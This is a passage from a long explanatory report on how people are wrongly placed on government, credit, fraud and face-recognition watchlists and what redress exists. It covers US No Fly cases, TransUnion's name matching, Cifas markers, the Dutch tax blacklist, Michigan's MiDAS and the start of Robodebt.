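Judge Pillard dissented. She argued that ordering Khalid's removal from the watchlist would make the TSA's decision irrelevant without overturning it. The Center can already do this by removing someone on its own, so she saw no reason a court could not order it to. She also doubted that the appeals court had in effect reviewed the watchlist entry, because the TSA's file may leave out some of what the Center knows, including evidence that would help the traveler. Her argument seems stronger, because the law at issue specifies which court reviews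 TSA orders and does not mention the watchlist.

Pillard thought Khalid could still challenge both listings. When the Center carries out its next regular review, its new decision replaces the TSA's old order, and a district court can then hear the challenge. Since the order dated from 2022, she thought he could sue again immediately. The majority also mentioned this possibility, but declined to decide whether a newer decision by the Center would have changed the result in this case.

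This route depends on the twice-yearly reviews taking place, and GAO found that the Center had no system for monitoring whether it did them on time. It also works only as long as Khalid stays out of the redress program, because another TSA order would again bar him from district court. Someone who already knows he is on the list may therefore be better off not using the redress program.

The proposed Freedom to Travel Act would remove the special rule for TSA orders and give people an explicit right to sue over travel restrictions. Papers, Please!, which campaigns against such restrictions, supports the bill.

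### People who can fly but are still on the watchlist

Americans on the rest of the watchlist have gained almost nothing from these reforms. They can complain about searches and delays, but the government still neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. Freedom of information requests seldom produce anything either, and an inquiry from a member of Congress mostly just starts the same redress process. In *Abdellatif* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that it could not order the Center to take anyone off the Selectee List, so those challenges also have to start in a district court.

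In *Elhady*, the first big challenge to the whole watchlist, 23 US citizens complained of long detentions at the border and other consequences. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the government had denied them due process, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. It held that the 23 had not proved a loss serious enough for the Constitution to require a hearing, so it did not decide whether the existing procedures were good enough.

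Ayman Soliman, an imam, may be able to prove such a loss. His account appears in *Ayman Fareh Soliman v. Kristi Noem*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that began in 2022 as *Soliman v. Mayorkas*. In February 2021 Oregon's prison service offered him a job as a chaplain, then withdrew the offer because an "FBI flag" had appeared in his background check. He submitted his fingerprints, which did not match the flagged FBI record, and got the job back. Two months later the flag appeared again when the prison where he would work ran its own check. He worked from home until September, when the prison service dismissed him to hire someone who could enter the prison.

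Soliman had also applied to DHS TRIP. In a reply dated the day after his dismissal, the program said it could "neither confirm nor deny" any information about him on federal watchlists. It also said it had made any necessary corrections, which left unclear whether it had corrected anything.

The government argued that its redress program, DHS TRIP, gave Soliman enough of a chance to clear his name. At a hearing, the judge asked what someone should do if he has no trouble flying but loses a job because of a flag. The government's lawyer conceded that such a person "cannot apply to DHS TRIP". In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that the government had shut Soliman out of his profession without giving him any way to object.

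The ruling lets Soliman seek evidence from the government, but he hasn't won the case. At this stage the judge had to accept his account as true, and nobody has officially confirmed that he is on the watchlist or that the flag came from it. The judge warned that inferences would not be enough at the next stage. If he wins, the government may have to create an appeal route for people whom the watchlist harms in ways unrelated to travel.

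### Getting off while the case is pending

Several people who sued have got off the list without winning a final judgment. In October 2014, four months after the *Latif* ruling, the government met a court deadline by clearing seven of the thirteen plaintiffs to fly, according to Common Dreams (2014). The other six could infer that they were still on the list. This was the first time the government had confirmed, even indirectly, that particular people were on it.

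A lawsuit can also prompt a review. Under an informal policy officials described to GAO, the Center coordinates one when someone who has sought redress over a watchlist matter also sues. The agencies involved have 10 days to send any new information that might affect the listing. Ordinary complaints have no overall deadline, so suing may lead to a quicker review even if no judge rules on the case.

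Removal from the list helps the traveler, but it can end a lawsuit before a court decides whether the listing was lawful. The government tried to end Yonas Fikre's case this way. Fikre, a US citizen, said FBI agents had questioned him in Sudan, told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to get him off it if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. Three years later the government removed him without explanation and argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

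In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Fikre to continue his case even though the government had taken him off the no-fly list. The government had promised not to put him back on the list based on the information it had at the time. The justices held that this promise was not enough, because it did not show that the government wouldn't list him again if he did the same things in the future.

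This protection does not cover everyone. In *Moharam v. TSA* (2025), the appeals court in Washington held that the Center's decision to remove Moharam from the list had replaced the TSA's order against him, so his challenge to that order was over. He could fly again, but the court never decided whether the TSA had been right to keep him on the list.

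## What can people do when a fraud or crime watchlist names them by mistake?

Banks, car dealers, shops and tax offices also consult watchlists. People can sometimes get a mistaken entry removed if they find out about it and know which organization made it. It is harder to get compensation or to have the mistake removed from other organizations' files.

### How name matching produces false matches

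In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman refused to sell him one, saying he was on "a terrorist list". The credit bureau TransUnion had matched his name with the names of two men on a US Treasury list of people with whom Americans may not do business. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, but the same credit report showed that Ramirez was born in 1976, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020).

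A careful name-matching system works in four steps.

1. It puts both names into a common form, for instance by ignoring accents and capital letters.
2. It compares them, often accepting similar spellings because people on the list may use variants. TransUnion's supplier matched "Cortez" with "Cortes".
3. It checks another detail, such as the date of birth, to tell namesakes apart.
4. It sends an alert if enough of the details agree.

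TransUnion's product skipped the third step, although the company used at least one extra detail when it matched people with tax liens and bankruptcies.

Skipping the date-of-birth check matters most for common names. Suppose 2,000 people share a name and one of them is on the list. A search by name alone flags all 2,000, 1,999 of them wrongly. If their birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years, there is only about a 9% chance that any of the others has the listed person's exact date of birth, so checking the date would probably remove every false match. List entries can be incomplete. One of the two in Ramirez's case lacked the last digit of the birth year, but knowing that the listed person was born in the 1960s would still have ruled him out.

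TransUnion later required an exact match of first and last names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If that rate is the share of screened people who were wrongly flagged, the stricter rule still produced about 5,000 false alerts for every million people screened. It also didn't help people who had the same first and last name as someone on the list. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

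Businesses have a reason to tolerate mistaken matches, because they face harsh fines for dealing with someone on the Treasury's list but usually lose only a sale by turning away an innocent customer. The Nissan salesman refused to check whether Ramirez was the man on the list, and sold the car to Ramirez's wife instead.

### Flagged but not yet harmed

When Ramirez called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no such alert. The company then mailed him a copy without the alert. A day later, it told him in a separate letter that he was a "potential match" but did not explain how to dispute this. He canceled a family vacation abroad. TransUnion removed the alert only after he had consulted a lawyer and written to the company.

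Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185 people who had received the same kind of letter between January and July 2011. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2021 that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the false alerts. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone during those seven months. The majority held that an inaccurate file that nobody else has seen does not cause the concrete harm that federal courts require.

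Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had given each consumer a right to accurate handling and that a violation of that right was enough to sue. The majority's rule keeps out people who never suffered from the mistake. But under the same rule, someone who discovers a false alert before applying for a mortgage can't get damages in federal court for the danger it poses. That person might get an order to correct the file if the risk is imminent and substantial, according to the legal research service Midpage. They could also try a state court, an option that Thomas raised and *Grokking the Supreme Court’s TransUnion Decision* (2021) discusses.

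Proving that the alert reached someone is difficult too. TransUnion settled the case in 2022 for $9 million, or more than $2,200 for each eligible person. The 6,332 people in the larger group could share in the money if they showed that a business had received their alert during the seven months. By then, that meant finding evidence of a credit check from eleven years earlier. Only 305 of them filed claims, and 147 of those claims were valid, according to the Northern District of California's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022).

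### Disputing an American credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets consumers dispute errors with a credit bureau, which must then investigate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, advises in *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* that they generally also have to contact the company that supplied the information. If the dispute fails, consumers can sue or complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau. Someone wrongly matched with a watchlist uses the same process, although most disputes concern ordinary debts.

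Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to get a $240,000 student loan off her credit report. The loan belonged to her ex-husband, and its account manager confirmed that she didn't owe it. According to ProPublica (2026), all three big credit bureaus said they had verified the debt as hers. She tried a fourth time by certified mail, but TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her, and she sued in January 2026.

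The bureaus may not be spending much time on each case. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes over 38 million items. If they had reviewed every item by hand, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

ProPublica also found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints sent through the CFPB in consumers' favor in 2024, but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Both declines came as the Trump administration cut back the CFPB. Equifax, which had just agreed to reform its dispute process under a binding order, showed no similar decline. This suggests that regulatory pressure makes a difference, as does an earlier drop in relief. According to the CFPB (2023), the share of complaints that ended in relief had fallen from nearly 25% to under 2% in 2021. It recovered after the regulator publicly criticized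 the credit bureaus.

The CFPB now reports better results. It says the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, usually a change to the report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. But total complaints to the CFPB also more than doubled in 2025, to 6.6 million, and 88% of them concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB also found that companies had been defining relief differently, so the rates are unreliable for comparing bureaus, and changes in labeling may explain part of the declines.

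The CFPB and the credit bureaus blame much of the growth in complaints on credit repair firms that challenge accurate debts for a fee. These firms are a real problem, but one proposed solution could also shut out people with genuine errors in their reports. The CFPB now tells consumers to dispute errors with the bureau first, and is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from those who haven't. About 90% of complainants say they have already done so. But TransUnion confirmed this in only around 30% of cases and Equifax in around 37%, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). If bureaus can send back complaints whenever their own records show no earlier dispute, they could turn away most of the people who say they filed one.

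### How a British fraud marker spreads

British companies in many industries share fraud warnings, known as markers, through Cifas, a fraud prevention service. In 2025 they filed more than 242,000 cases of identity fraud and more than 206,000 of "misuse of facility", such as using a bank account to move stolen money. Misuse cases rose 43% from the previous year, according to *What is Fraudscape 2026* by Gherson, a law firm that people approach for help challenging markers.

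Suppose a credit card company decides that a customer lied on his application, closes his card and files a fraud marker against him. His bank sees the marker during a routine check and gives him notice that it will close his current account. He applies to two other banks, which also see the marker and refuse him. Of the four companies, only the credit card company examined any evidence.

A Cifas marker can affect more than banking. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against financial companies, considered the case of a customer who had fallen behind on her payments to the retailer Freemans. In June 2025 her employer called her to a disciplinary interview and told her that Freemans had filed a Cifas marker and that her job was at risk. Markers meant to protect people can also harm them. One type, which carries the words "Do Not Reject", warns companies that criminals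 have impersonated the person. The Ombudsman dealt with a man whose marker of this type seems to have been misread by another business.

On paper, the standard for filing a fraud marker is much stricter than the "reasonable suspicion" required for a terrorist watchlist entry. The company must have evidence of deliberate fraud, and it may not file a marker against someone who acted unwittingly, as the Financial Ombudsman Service explained in a case against TSB. The bank has the burden of proof.

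People who suspect that Cifas holds a marker against them can ask it for a copy of their data, which shows which company filed the marker. They must then complain to that company, which can remove the entry. If the company refuses, they can go to the Ombudsman or to Cifas, which will review the case, according to its *Complaints Form*.

The Ombudsman can examine the bank's evidence and order it to remove the marker. Santander, for example, had reported "Mr G" because his details matched those on earlier fraudulent applications, and the marker caused him trouble when he tried to remortgage. In late 2025 the ombudsman in the case, Rippengale (2025), told Santander to remove the marker and pay him £200.

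| | American credit dispute | British Cifas marker |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Dispute with the bureau and the company that supplied the data | Complaint to the company that filed the marker |
| If that fails | A complaint to the CFPB, which forwards it to the bureau, or a lawsuit | A review by Cifas or a ruling by the Ombudsman |
| Success rate | Under 1% at Experian in 2025 for complaints through the CFPB, much higher at Equifax | 30% at the Ombudsman in 2025/26 for complaints of all kinds |

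The success rates do not show which system corrects more mistakes. The British figure, from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026), includes car loans and insurance, and was 34% the year before. Cifas upheld only 13% of the 109 complaints it received about fraud cases in 2016, according to its *Consumer Affairs*, but that figure is old and represents only about 14 complaints. The British system's clearer advantage is that someone other than the accuser reviews the evidence, without the customer having to sue.

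### Why companies refuse to give reasons

An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service said Halifax did not have to tell "Mrs A" why it had filed a marker against her. He suggested she ask Cifas for details. She replied that she couldn't provide evidence against reasons she didn't know.

The law limits what banks can tell customers. In Britain, it is a crime for a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspected money laundering if this is likely to harm an investigation. American banks may not reveal such reports either. An employee who isn't sure what the law allows therefore has good reason to say nothing. Like other operators, banks also worry about teaching fraudsters what to avoid.

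But these rules protect reports to the authorities, not every fact about a fraud marker. Cifas shows people their own entries on request, so they can find out whether they have a marker. The Financial Ombudsman Service also publishes decisions that discuss specific evidence. In one case, an investigator sided with Halifax because the customer had registered her banking app on the phone used for the disputed transactions. A bank could often tell a customer which transaction it objects to without mentioning any report to the police.

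The argument is even weaker for a mistaken name match. TransUnion's letter to Ramirez included the birth dates and passport details of the two men on the Treasury's list, so leaving out instructions for disputing the match didn't protect a secret.

### Face recognition in shops

Some shops check the faces of people who enter against a watchlist of suspected thieves and troublemakers. Software converts a camera image of each face into a set of measurements and searches the list for a similar face. According to Fortune (2022), the British supermarket chain Southern Co-op listed people it had identified as offenders itself, not people with convictions. An innocent shopper can therefore get into trouble because the software confuses two faces or because somebody put the wrong person on the list.

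In the best-known action against such a system, the US Federal Trade Commission announced in December 2023 a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance. The agency said that between 2012 and 2020 the software had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers.

In Britain, B&M, Sainsbury's and Home Bargains use the facial recognition system Facewatch. The company claims 99.98% accuracy and sent more than 50,000 alerts in March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*. If 0.02% of its alerts are wrong, that is about ten false alerts in a month. If the software instead wrongly flags 0.02% of innocent visitors, every 10 million visits produce 2,000 false alerts. A test of face recognition also does not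 measure whether the people on the list stole anything.

A former security guard said shops had put some innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). The group, which campaigns against facial recognition, had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year. The true number is probably higher, since most people thrown out of a shop don't contact a campaign group.

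In April 2025, staff at a B&M in Cardiff stopped Byron Long, a wrongly accused shopper aged 66, and told him in front of other customers that he was barred. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, has since opened an investigation into B&M, according to Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case*. An earlier inquiry by the regulator had already led Facewatch to put up more signs, send fewer alerts and share information about fewer offenders, as Biometric Update reported. Limiting what shops share means that a mistake reaches fewer of them, but it hasn't prevented new mistakes.

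Sainsbury's was expanding face recognition to 150 shops in July 2026 to deter repeat offenders, according to the OECD's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout* (2026). In August it paused the system in its Dulwich shop after an innocent man was flagged, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026).

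Wrongly flagged shoppers can complain to the shop, to Facewatch or to the data regulator. Some told The Guardian that Facewatch's complaint process was opaque, and one called it "guilty until proven innocent". No equivalent of the Financial Ombudsman can weigh the evidence of a theft and order the shop to take a shopper off its list.

### The Dutch tax blacklist

From 2013 to 2020 the Dutch tax authority kept a secret list of suspected fraudsters, the FSV. It contained about 270,000 people, including minors and parents affected by the childcare benefit affair, according to DutchNews (2021). The authority had kept a similar list since 2001. It stopped using the FSV after journalists from Trouw and RTL Nieuws revealed it.

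People had no way to get off the Dutch tax authorities' blacklist, and an anonymous tip from an angry neighbor or a jealous ex could be enough to put them on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The head of the data regulator said that people with Turkish, Moroccan or Eastern European nationality faced extra checks. Officials also treated gifts to mosques as a risk factor.

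Many tax employees could see the entries. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, the authority used them to assess tax returns, design risk models and decide whether to fine people in debt, and it shared data with other government bodies. An unfounded tip could therefore affect decisions by officials who did not know where it came from.

In 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million, its largest fine up to then. This included €1 million for having no legal basis for the list and €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. In March 2025 the government announced compensation for about 13,000 people, roughly 5% of those on the list. DutchNews (2025) reports that, according to the finance ministry, most of the others would get only an apology because they had suffered no disadvantage. That they suffered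 none is hard to establish, because so many people and agencies had access to the data.

### Does correcting one record correct the copies?

Getting an entry corrected on one watchlist usually doesn't correct it everywhere, unless every organisation keeps checking the original list. The Cifas fraud database comes closest to working this way. Once the company that filed a marker removes it, new searches of the database should no longer find it. But that doesn't reopen accounts that other banks have already closed. The Ombudsman's order in Mr G's case applied only to Santander, so any other company that had turned him down could leave its decision unchanged.

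American credit bureaus keep separate files, and a correction at one doesn't automatically reach the others. ProPublica describes a Texan who disputed a fraudulent account with Equifax, TransUnion and Experian, but only Equifax provided relief. In Sheppard's case, the bureaus did not accept a correction even from the loan's account manager.

Ramirez had a different problem. The Treasury's list and his name were both accurate, but software wrongly matched him to someone on the list. TransUnion could remove its own alert, but any other company that searched by name alone would make the same mistake. Someone in his position needs a lasting way to show that he is not the person on the list, like the number that travelers can get after a mistaken match at the airport. No credit bureau can provide that for every bank and car dealer.

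The Rite Aid order dealt with copies more directly. It required the company to delete the face images it had collected and any software built from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the data to do the same. The company that spread the data must therefore contact the recipients, and it is much better placed than a shopper to know who they are.

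## How did automated fraud accusations in Michigan and Australia go wrong?

Most of the harm from the Dutch tax blacklist came through officials who consulted it. Michigan's unemployment agency and the Australian government took most officials out of the process. Their software compared two sets of records, treated a mismatch as an overpayment and sent the person a bill. Michigan's software also issued a finding of fraud.

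Both systems followed fixed rules and did not depend on advanced technology. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called Michigan's "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in its 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people the system had accused. Each system had a rule that could make honest reporting look like cheating.

### How averaging creates income that nobody earned

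Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but employers in Michigan reported wages by the quarter. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it spread the quarterly total evenly over all 13 weeks.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. She truthfully reports no earnings for those seven weeks. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter, which averages about $462 a week over 13 weeks. To the agency, she now appears to have $462 of undeclared income in each of the seven weeks, or $3,231 in all.

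The average is also $538 too low for each of the six weeks she worked. Over the whole quarter, the two errors cancel out. But she claimed no benefits while she was working, so the second error doesn't reduce what the agency says she owes. If she received $300 a week in benefits and the agency treats all of it as overpaid, she owes $2,100. Michigan's maximum penalty of four times the overpayment adds $8,400.

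If someone earns w a week in k weeks out of n and claims benefits in the rest, averaging creates this much false income:

w × k × (n − k) / n.

The error from averaging is zero for a person who worked every week and largest for one who worked about half the weeks. Averaging is therefore accurate for people with steady jobs, who seldom need benefits, and least accurate for people who move in and out of work.

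Averaging over a longer period can make the error much bigger. Australia's system, known as Robodebt, spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. If a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and spends the second half on benefits, annual averaging puts $1,000 into every fortnight, so $13,000 appears undeclared. Quarterly averaging would cause no error, because he worked throughout two quarters and not at all in the other two.

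Khadija Cole, one of the five who sued in Michigan, seems to have had her quarterly earnings averaged across the weeks. The agency decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks in 2014. Based on these figures, it demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Averaging produces identical weekly amounts, but so does a salary. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case doesn't prove that the wages were false.

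### From a mismatch to a garnished paycheck

Michigan launched its $47 million system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Around the same time, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, according to Gilman. Until August 2015, a case could go through six steps without anyone looking at it.

1. Discrepancy. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with benefit claims from as long as six years earlier.
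2. Questionnaire. It posted questions to the claimant's online account, or mailed them to people who had chosen paper. They had 10 days to answer online and 14 days on paper.
3. Finding. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intention to deceive.
4. Debt. MiDAS issued a demand for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
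5. Appeal. The claimant had 30 days to contest the finding.
6. Collection. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had tax refunds intercepted. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

The third step contains the most serious flaw. The penalty was for deliberate deception, but MiDAS could not determine whether someone had acted deliberately. It inferred intent from silence or a ticked box, so people who had misread a form got the same penalty as people who had lied on it.

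The questionnaire made it hard for claimants to give an informed answer. According to a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it asked whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits, but not about any particular job or week. An older form had included facts about the accusation. The new one omitted these, along with any warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

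CSG, a consulting company the agency had hired, recommended stating the amount at stake and making clear that a response was required. It also wanted an examiner to review each decision the software proposed. The agency did none of this for the cases it fully automated, but it followed CSG's advice to average earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

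According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major fault in how the agency had imported data into MiDAS. As a result, the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

### Why people didn't answer

Evidence that emerged during the MiDAS lawsuit shows that people could miss an accusation in several ways. The evidence is more mixed than the plaintiffs' original allegation that questionnaires sat unread in abandoned online accounts, with no email or letter to alert anyone. Many descriptions of MiDAS match that allegation.

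Patti Jo Cahoo had chosen online notices, and the agency emailed her in 2014 telling her to check her account. But she had stopped claiming benefits the year before, and she said the email gave no sign that it was important. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. She discovered how much she owed when she checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy. The bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

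Kristen Mendyk had chosen paper mail, and the agency wrote to an address where she no longer lived. The post office returned several of the letters, but the agency still collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Michelle Davison's first notice also came back undelivered. She gave the agency her new address by phone in December 2014, but it never resent the questionnaire and issued another fraud finding in January.

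These claimants were partly responsible for what they missed, because they had agreed to check their accounts or keep their addresses up to date. But a person who has found work has little reason to keep reading messages from the unemployment office, and missing one is very weak evidence of fraud. If innocent and guilty people miss such messages equally often, a missed message does not change the probability of guilt.

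### Five levels of appeal that few people reached

On paper, Michigan offered more chances to appeal than any platform described above. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. A federal appeals court gave these procedures considerable weight in its 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). It held that the four remaining plaintiffs could not sue two senior officials personally, because the agency had sent notices and offered a hearing months or years before it took any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

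Few cases reached a judge. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In another 62,784 cases, the accused person did not appeal, so appeals resolved about 7% of the total.

The appeal process failed mainly because people were poorly notified. Anyone who missed the questionnaire was likely to miss the fraud finding too, since the agency sent both to the same account or address. Those who did open the envelope found two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither notice mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason, so someone who found them after 30 days had no way of knowing that an appeal might still be accepted.

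The agency's call center did not answer 89% of the 263,726 calls it received in two separate weeks of 2014, according to an Auditor General's report described in Michigan Building Trades' *News briefs*. Some people called the collections department instead. Staff there told callers who asked about an appeal to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounted in a 2021 ruling.

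Michigan's Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or changed the rest, or sent them back to the agency. But more than 26,000 cases were waiting for a hearing in April 2015.

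Even an appeal filed on time didn't necessarily stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes one such case. In December 2014 the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested through the agency's website before the deadline. The agency forwarded his protest to the hearings office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund.

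Bauserman sued on September 9. Three weeks later, the agency reviewed the information he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void." He had been entitled to the benefits all along, and the agency returned his money. He had needed almost ten months to correct the mistake, even though his own documents disproved the findings.

Teddy Broe, who joined Bauserman's lawsuit, missed his notices because they were in an online account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain this. The agency seized his tax refunds the next month. It at first rejected his appeal as too late, but ruled in his favor that November.

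### What the 93% figure covers

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a review of 22,427 cases, 20,965 of which turned out not to involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The unemployment agency did the review itself in 2016 with the U.S. Department of Labor.

In 2019, a federal appeals court credited the review to Michigan's Auditor General, and others have repeated this. The court may have confused the review with the Auditor General's report on judges' decisions, which gave a very similar figure for a different group of cases. The agency's own statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), is more reliable here. It describes the 2016 work as the agency's review of cases that the computer had decided alone.

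The 93% figure therefore doesn't cover cases in which an employee took part. The agency began reviewing those cases in January 2017, after pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, and published final results for both groups that August.

| Who reviewed the findings | Which cases | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, as reported in February 2016 | Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% |
| The agency and the U.S. Department of Labor, 2016 | 22,427 decided by computer | 93% |
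| The agency, final result in August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer, with no appeal | 85% |
| The agency, final result in August 2017 | 22,589 referred to an investigator, with no appeal | 44% |

Across the last two rows, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. This is the best single figure for the period because it covers every case that nobody appealed, not just the first batch reviewed.

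The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency didn't refer cases to them at random and may have sent them those with stronger evidence. Staff also applied the same rules as the software, including the one that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

Even the distinction between the two groups is unclear. An agency witness attributed the findings against Mendyk to an examiner, but the computer log shows that an employee opened the cases and software then moved them from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

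People cleared of fraud might still have had to repay benefits, though not to pay a penalty four times as large. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

Averaging was a particularly common reason for reversals in the cases that staff had handled. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of these cases, and it attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. The Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging. The agency now dropped such accusations unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which the agency said was often difficult to obtain. A few of the people it cleared may have hidden income. But an unemployed person could hardly have been expected to get weekly wage records from an employer in ten days if a state agency struggled to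 do so.

The review probably missed some mistakes too. In another 15% of those reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and got new information. It could not get such information from people it failed to reach, so some of them may still have a false fraud finding on record.

The final review covered 49,910 people, which is consistent with the usual description of "over 40,000" accused. It is unclear how many of them went bankrupt. Gilman gives two figures, more than 1,000 (about 2% of the people accused) and more than 11,000 (about 22%), each from a different news article. The agency's reviews did not count bankruptcies, so they can't settle the question. Many of the accused had recently lost a job, and neither figure shows how many would have gone bankrupt anyway.

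### How long Michigan took to stop

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

Turning them off did not help people the system had already accused, and the agency did not readily accept that it had done wrong. In September 2015 a federal official wrote to Moffet-Massey that every fraud finding required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make one. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. In May 2016 an agency spokesman still insisted that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information,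 according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016).

The spokesman also argued, more reasonably, that federal rules required prompt decisions and the agency couldn't wait indefinitely for replies. A deadline justifies deciding on the available evidence, but not treating missing evidence as proof of deceit. The agency could have recovered an overpayment without calling it fraud.

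A state law also prohibited the agency from re-examining old cases. The Department of Labor said the law didn't apply, because Michigan had been violating federal rules when it made the accusations. Otherwise, the people who had missed the 30-day deadline might never have had their cases reviewed.

The state also had money at stake. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a special fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The false accusations added to the fund and gave the state no financial reason to look for mistakes, though this doesn't show that anyone kept MiDAS running for the revenue.

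Michigan eventually passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Robodebt put the burden of proof on recipients

Australia began using Robodebt in 2016, the year after Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings. The government hoped to save $4.77 billion by recovering overpaid benefits and employing fewer people to do it. Moynihan's *Robodebt*, which draws on research he did with four colleagues, describes how the system worked.

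Unlike MiDAS, Robodebt claimed overpayments without formally accusing each person of fraud. Many recipients still felt accused because ministers and newspapers kept confusing overpayment with fraud. The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, said on television that people would have to repay their debts and "may end up in prison".

The scheme first sent a letter to whatever address the agency had on file. The letter told the recipient to repay by a certain date but did not identify the period of the supposed overpayment or explain what income information would disprove it. There was no phone number to call, and recipients were not told that they could get more time.

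The letter sent people to a website, where they had to scroll through a legal document and click "Next". Text at the bottom of the page explained that clicking meant admitting the debt and agreeing to repay it. Many people lost the chance to object because they clicked to find out how.

When people did not respond after several notices, the government registered the debt, took any tax refund, and passed the rest to private debt collectors. Officials treated the lack of a response as confirmation that the calculation was right, so the scheme looked more accurate when its letters reached fewer people.

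To disprove the debt, the man in the earlier example would have to show that he earned all his income in the first half of the year. He would first have to work out which year the government meant, then get payslips from an employer he had left, possibly years before. The government had the correct total but had made a false assumption, and he had to supply the evidence to correct it. Casual workers with several employers would have to find even more records.

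### Warnings and tribunal rulings that didn't stop Robodebt

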